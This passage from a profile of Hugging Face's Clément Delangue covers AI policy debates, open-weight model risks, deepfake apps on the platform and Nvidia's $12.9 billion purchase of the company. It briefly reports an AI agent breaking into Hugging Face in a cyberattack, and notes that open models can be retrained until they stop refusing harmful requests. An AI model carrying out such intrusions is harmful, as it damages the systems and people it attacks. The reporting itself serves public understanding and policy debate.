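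Brennan then asked whether Delangue wanted the "kill switch" bill, a bipartisan proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that are too dangerous. He did not answer yes or no, but repeated that the trouble had come from unreleased models and that the solution was to give more people access. As Brennan described the bill, however, a shutdown order could apply to a model still being tested, so Delangue's reply does not really address it. Such an order would be hardest to carry out for the open models he promotes, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

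Delangue wants mandatory disclosure whenever an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. Companies would publish the agent's "traces", meaning the instructions its engineers gave it and the steps it then took, so that outsiders could tell a human mistake from a fault in the system or the model. He also wants such attacks to stay illegal and the companies behind the agents to be accountable for them. Disclosure is his most practical proposal, and Hugging Face had already partly met it by publishing a 23-page report on the intrusion, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI did include a line from Delangue at the bottom of its announcement, saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (quoted in Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*).

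### Weights that nobody can recall

If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its provider can change it, block particular users or withdraw it. Once weights are published, anyone may have a copy the provider cannot control, and a user with some skill can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Amodei made a version of this objection in July 2026, writing that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to open models or monitor their use (ChinaTechNews). He also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning them, and proposed mandatory safety testing for open and closed models alike. His colleague Guillaume Princen went further in October, saying that open models carry more risk by definition (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*).

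Defenders of open weights doubt that the testing rule would be as neutral as it sounds. The software developer Xe Iaso argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) that Anthropic's position amounts to a ban. Whether it does depends on the test. An open model could pass if it only has to be safe as its developer ships it, but perhaps no capable open model could pass if it has to stay safe after strangers have retrained it.

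The safeguards Delangue listed in 2023 do not answer the objection. One was the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, but a user running the program at home can turn the filter off. Limits on downloading work only until someone shares a copy, and a licence deters mainly people who worry about being sued. His later argument, that open models help defenders keep up with attackers, is better, but it concerns cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a bug and then fix it. Iaso also quotes Anthropic's warning about biological attacks. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would not provide everyone else with a vaccine in time, so the balance between attackers and defenders could be very different.

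Some AI tools harm people who have no use for them. On 30 July 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue about sexual deepfakes made with applications on his platform. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), relies on a WIRED investigation and research by the watchdog AI Forensics. The researchers found that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing applications would undress a clothed woman in a photograph when given a six-word prompt. Of nearly 500 applications they reviewed, only 3% showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked users' prompts.

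AI Forensics also put up its own applications, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded what people requested. Some 73% of requests were sexual, and more than 80% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, which is at least about 58% of all requests. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. Even much lower figures would be alarming, but these come from the researchers' own applications and may not hold for the whole site.

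The applications run through Hugging Face's website, so the company can take them down, whereas it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. According to the letter, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted and said it was working on the problem, but it also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what it had tried. That is a fair question, given that Delangue had told Congress three years earlier that the company held itself accountable for its ethical work.

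Delangue's commercial interest also matters most in moderation. Stan calls his argument about silos "convenient" for a company whose whole business is hosting open models, and most of what he says about openness is convenient in the same way. Anthropic's warnings suit its business just as well, since it sells access to closed models. Readers can judge these arguments on their merits, whoever makes them, but moderation is harder to judge from outside because the company that decides how much checking is feasible also has to pay for it.

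## Running the company since 2023 and the sale to Nvidia

### Robots, storage and rented computers

The Series D was Hugging Face's last funding round before the sale, according to Fortune (2026). By August 2026 the company had about 250 employees and had bought six small companies. Thomas Wolf told The Next Web that these purchases were "opportunistic" and that the company first looked for talented teams already working in the open, then considered whether their subject made sense.

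In April 2025, Hugging Face bought Pollen Robotics, a French startup further from its old business than any of its other purchases. Developers had quickly taken up Hugging Face's open-source software library for robots, but they needed a robot to run it on, and Wolf found that even the cheapest cost several thousand dollars. The company therefore began selling a robot arm for about $100 and bought Pollen to build more cheap hardware. Its later products include Reachy Mini, a desktop robot kit for roughly $300 to $500, and Microduck, a 25-centimetre robot on two legs for $399. Owners can train Microduck from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements and gets a score for each attempt.

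The robots have brought in little money so far. Orders for Microduck reached $2.6 million after its launch, for about 6,500 robots. The company expected to sell 20,000 units of its first kit in 2026, but that kit costs well under $500, so those sales would bring in well under $10 million.

Storage and computing matter more. The Hub holds petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of weights and datasets, so Hugging Face's engineers had to build an efficient system to store them. The company now sells space on that system. In June 2026 the AI developer Arcee moved its data there from Amazon's storage service, in a deal worth several million dollars. Hugging Face also passes customers' requests on to other companies' computers and handles the billing. With Nvidia, it runs a service that rents out large clusters of chips for individual training runs. Nvidia was already a business partner and a shareholder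 before it became the buyer.

The platform also kept growing. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the announcement by Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, lists more than 18 million users, up from the 15 million Delangue gave in June, along with 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Huang also wrote that more than 200,000 companies use the site. On television the same day he called them "enterprise customers", which is probably too generous, since even if all of them paid, the average would be about $750 a year.

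In June 2026 Delangue announced an annual run-rate (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $100 million, or a little over $8 million a month. About two months later, The Next Web put the figure at roughly $150 million, or $12.5 million a month. Revenue could have grown 50% in two months, because the company had just started signing multi-million-dollar storage contracts. But one unusually good month could also produce that jump, and the two figures may not count quite the same things.

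### The investment he reportedly refused

Nvidia had tried to buy a larger stake before. The Financial Times reported in January 2026 that Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the previous year, which would have bought about 7% of the company at a valuation of $7 billion. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, the newspaper reported that the founders refused because the deal would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and they wanted to keep the platform independent.

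Delangue neither confirmed nor denied the offer when reporters asked about it in September. He said coverage of the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality" because Hugging Face never comments on it. He also volunteered that the company had turned down "quite a lot" of acquisition offers over the years, which fits what he was saying in 2021.

If the report is right, Delangue refused to sell Nvidia 7% of Hugging Face to keep it independent, then agreed about a year later to sell Nvidia the whole company. The two decisions are partly compatible. A large minority stake would have made customers suspect Nvidia's influence while leaving Hugging Face to cover its own costs, whereas a full owner has a reason to spend heavily on it. But the sale gives up far more independence than the investment would have, so something else must have changed.

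### Why he went to Nvidia

Delangue explained the sale most fully in CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), the transcript of a joint interview on 3 September, the day of the announcement. He said that over the summer he and his colleagues concluded that open-source AI was at a turning point and "needed more resources, more scale, more visibility." They went to see Huang and had a deal a few weeks later.

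The interviewer, Becky Quick, asked whether the July intrusion had been the catalyst. Delangue answered that it had shown how much the company needed open models. He described two paths for the field, one in which everybody rents AI from a few closed providers such as Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, and another in which people own and modify their AI. He wanted Hugging Face to have 100 million "AI builders" within a few years, more than five times as many as it had.

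He also cited an open letter from July that urged Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely. Huang had backed it, and 25 companies and organisations, including Hugging Face, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, had signed it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia : Hugging Face défend l’IA open source* (2026). Delangue told Quick that the letter came before the sale talks and showed him that the two companies had the same mission.

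All of this explains why Delangue would want Nvidia as an ally, but not why he needed to sell the company. Hugging Face had handled the intrusion with its own staff and hardware. Its run-rate had just risen by half, so it could presumably have raised a large round from several investors, as it did in 2023. Delangue has not said publicly why that would not have been enough.

The founders may have agreed to sell partly because other companies were already trying to buy Hugging Face. Huang said there were other bidders and that $12.9 billion "is what it took to close the deal". SiliconANGLE reports that Salesforce, the lead investor in 2023, had sought to buy the company before Nvidia did. Delangue would not name the bidders, but said he had gone to Huang first. These accounts are consistent if another company's approach led the founders to consider a sale and Delangue then went to the buyer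 he preferred. Huang recalled that his first reaction was to wish Hugging Face would stay independent.

### The terms and the price

The exact price in Huang's announcement is $12,930,300,000. Nvidia will pay Hugging Face's stockholders about $11.9 billion in cash and give employees up to $1 billion in equity to persuade them to stay, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator on the same day. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports the same split. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

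Divided evenly among 250 people, the retention money would be $4 million each. Delangue declined to comment when Quick asked about it, but Huang had already confirmed it, explaining, "Hugging Face is all about the talent."

The headline figure includes retention money, which is payment for future work and not for existing shares, so it is slightly too high to compare with earlier valuations. The table gives the price with and without the retention money.

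| Compared with | Full price, $12.93 billion | Stockholders' part, $11.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 run-rate, $100 million | 129 times | 119 times |
| Later reported run-rate, $150 million | 86 times | 79 times |
| 2023 valuation, $4.5 billion | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Valuation in the reported 2025 offer, $7 billion | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |

Even the lowest revenue multiple is very high, though investors accepted a higher one in 2022. Investors who bought in August 2023 will have made about 38% a year over the three years to the announcement, based on the stockholders' part of the price and assuming the company has issued no new shares since. They include AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, so some of Nvidia's cash will go to its competitors. Kevin Durant's $250,000 investment was reportedly worth around $60 million before the final price was known, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms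 it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026).

The price is less than two weeks of Nvidia's revenue. The Next Web calls the deal Nvidia's largest acquisition by far, ahead of its $6.9 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Fortune (2026) ranks it second because it counts a deal of about $20 billion in December 2025, in which Nvidia licensed the chip startup Groq's technology and hired its leaders without formally buying the company.

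Nvidia is paying this much for more than Hugging Face's $150 million of revenue. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, estimates that seven companies account for about 70% of Nvidia's sales. They include OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which are developing their own chips. If thousands of smaller companies run open models instead of renting closed ones, Nvidia gains customers that cannot design a chip. Nvidia has also guaranteed to pay for computing capacity if its big customers leave it idle, and Hugging Face's users could use that capacity.

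### The dispute over neutrality

Huang promised that developers will choose their own models, software frameworks, cloud providers and computing platforms, and that they won't need Nvidia's chips to work on Hugging Face or run models through it. The securities filing includes a commitment to support other chipmakers' hardware. Delangue told CNBC that Hugging Face would run as an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia.

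Eric Hartford, who created an open-weight model called Dolphin, told Forlini why he doubts this. He calls the Transformers library "the gatekeeper for model releases". When a developer invents a new kind of model, most people cannot load it with their usual commands until the library includes code for it. Hugging Face's staff decide what goes in, and making the model run well on each make of chip takes further work. Hartford thinks the library has always leaned towards Nvidia because most users have Nvidia chips. Under Nvidia's ownership, he argues, the staff will also have a financial reason to favour those chips and neglect the others, though he does not allege a plot.

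I find this more persuasive than the promises, mainly because the promises do not rule it out. A model can be available for AMD's chips but arrive three months late or run at half the speed it should, without anyone having required Nvidia hardware. The retention plan adds to the problem, since it presumably pays the staff in Nvidia shares, whose value depends on selling Nvidia chips.

Nvidia's ability to favour its own chips would be limited. The library's code is open, so AMD or Google could pay engineers to improve its support for their chips, and if Hugging Face refused their work they could publish their own version. Anyone may also copy most of the models to another site. Michael Monaghan, an investor quoted by Axios, points out that neutrality keeps the developers there, and Nvidia would be foolish to pay $12.9 billion for a community and then drive it away. That is a good reason to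 expect no open favouritism, but a weaker reason to rule out a gradual tilt, because moving 18 million people to a new site is hard and few of them would bother over a delay on hardware they don't use.

Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios that owning the site will also let Nvidia see which models, datasets and designs are catching on weeks before they make the news. The Hub already has a public list of trending models, but an owner could see more, and the published promises cover developers' choices, not data. Nvidia also competes on the platform with more than 500 of its own models, which it could easily promote.

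The case for the sale is based on the resources Nvidia can supply. Huang offers money, engineers and infrastructure to improve the site's reliability, safety and model testing. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Axios that Hugging Face "likely needs deeper pockets to scale". Access to chips may matter more than money. In *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes startups that run open models for customers and cannot get enough chips because OpenAI and Anthropic are buying so much capacity. A subsidiary of Nvidia should have less trouble getting chips, which would benefit its users.

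Delangue and Nvidia both want more open models and more people using them, but their interests differ when a model would run more cheaply on another company's chip. Delangue has argued for years that AI should not depend on a few companies, and after the sale his ability to act on that view will depend on Nvidia. The Next Web suggests checking whether tools for competing chips stay as easy to publish and find as they are now. An even better test would be to measure how long new models take to work properly on each make of chip, starting before the sale closes to provide a baseline.

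Hartford also complained that Hugging Face never found a way for model creators to earn money, saying "if I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich." The creators' work is a large part of what Nvidia is buying, and none of the price goes to them as creators. But they chose to give their models away, and Hugging Face stored and distributed the models for free.

It is also unclear who should get paid. Many models on the Hub are fine-tuned versions of other people's, so payments for them would have to be split among several developers, and a charge per download would put off the users who make the site valuable. Splitting the stockholders' $11.9 billion equally among 3 million models would give each about $4,000. But a fund for the creators of the most popular models would have been affordable, and Hartford is right that the company had ten years to try something.

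### The Justice Department's questions

On 28 October 2026, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was looking into the purchase. Officials were asking whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Their concern is close to Hartford's, but the Justice Department could go to court to stop the deal.

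The report relied on two unnamed sources. The department and Nvidia declined to comment, and Hugging Face did not respond. Officials routinely ask questions about purchases of this size, and they had not sued or announced any objection. But they were already investigating Nvidia's conduct more widely, including its stakes in other companies and whether it pressures buyers of its chips. They were also reportedly examining whether Nvidia had arranged the Groq deal to avoid a merger review.

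In 2022, Nvidia gave up its $40 billion attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors license, after competition authorities in the United States and Europe objected. Like Hugging Face, Arm supplied the whole industry and would have come under the control of one company in it. But competitors can already copy the Transformers library freely, while they need permission to copy Arm's designs. I expect this to make the Hugging Face deal easier to defend, perhaps with binding conditions in place of voluntary promises. Such conditions would answer some of Hartford's objection if they covered the quality and timing of support for other chips.

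### Huang's resignation

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect on 12 November 2026, ten weeks after he announced the purchase. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and the board began looking for a permanent one (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *Jensen Huang or Not, NVIDIA Is Still the One to Beat*).

Delangue responded on X. According to Le Monde Informatique, which printed his post in French, he called it a really sad day and promised to fight harder than ever for open-source AI because it was too important to slow down now. He did not suggest that the sale was in doubt.

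He had good reason to be sorry, since he had presented the sale as an agreement with Huang personally, and Huang had made the promises of openness. Lambert, who calls the resignation a major setback for American open models, distinguishes Nvidia's commercial interest in them from Huang's enthusiasm. Nvidia still has that interest because it wants more customers than a handful of giant companies. But Lambert thinks the generous funding for open models was one of Huang's own bets and "will very likely dry up" while Nvidia concentrates on delivering chips. He also expects the loss of Huang's political protection to hurt open models if state or federal lawmakers move against them.

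Lambert was writing two days after the resignation, before the new management had said much. Delangue sold mainly because Hugging Face needed more resources. If Lambert is right, the company could end up with less support than Delangue had counted on when he gave up its independence.

Kress tried to calm such fears on 17 November, in her first call with analysts as interim chief executive. She reaffirmed Nvidia's commitment to open models and said the two companies would together expand Hugging Face's platform and make intelligence more open, more capable and easier to access, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变* (2026), a Chinese version of a TechCrunch report. Her wording was almost the same as that of Huang's September announcement. No analyst asked about the purchase. Nvidia's results filing that day still listed the agreement, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27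 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The plan had not changed, but Kress made no firmer promises than before, and a permanent successor may have other priorities.

In early December 2026 the sale had not yet closed. Delangue was still chief executive of Hugging Face, which remained a separate company. He, Chaumond and Wolf plan to join Nvidia with the rest of the staff when the deal closes, and to keep running Hugging Face under its own name.
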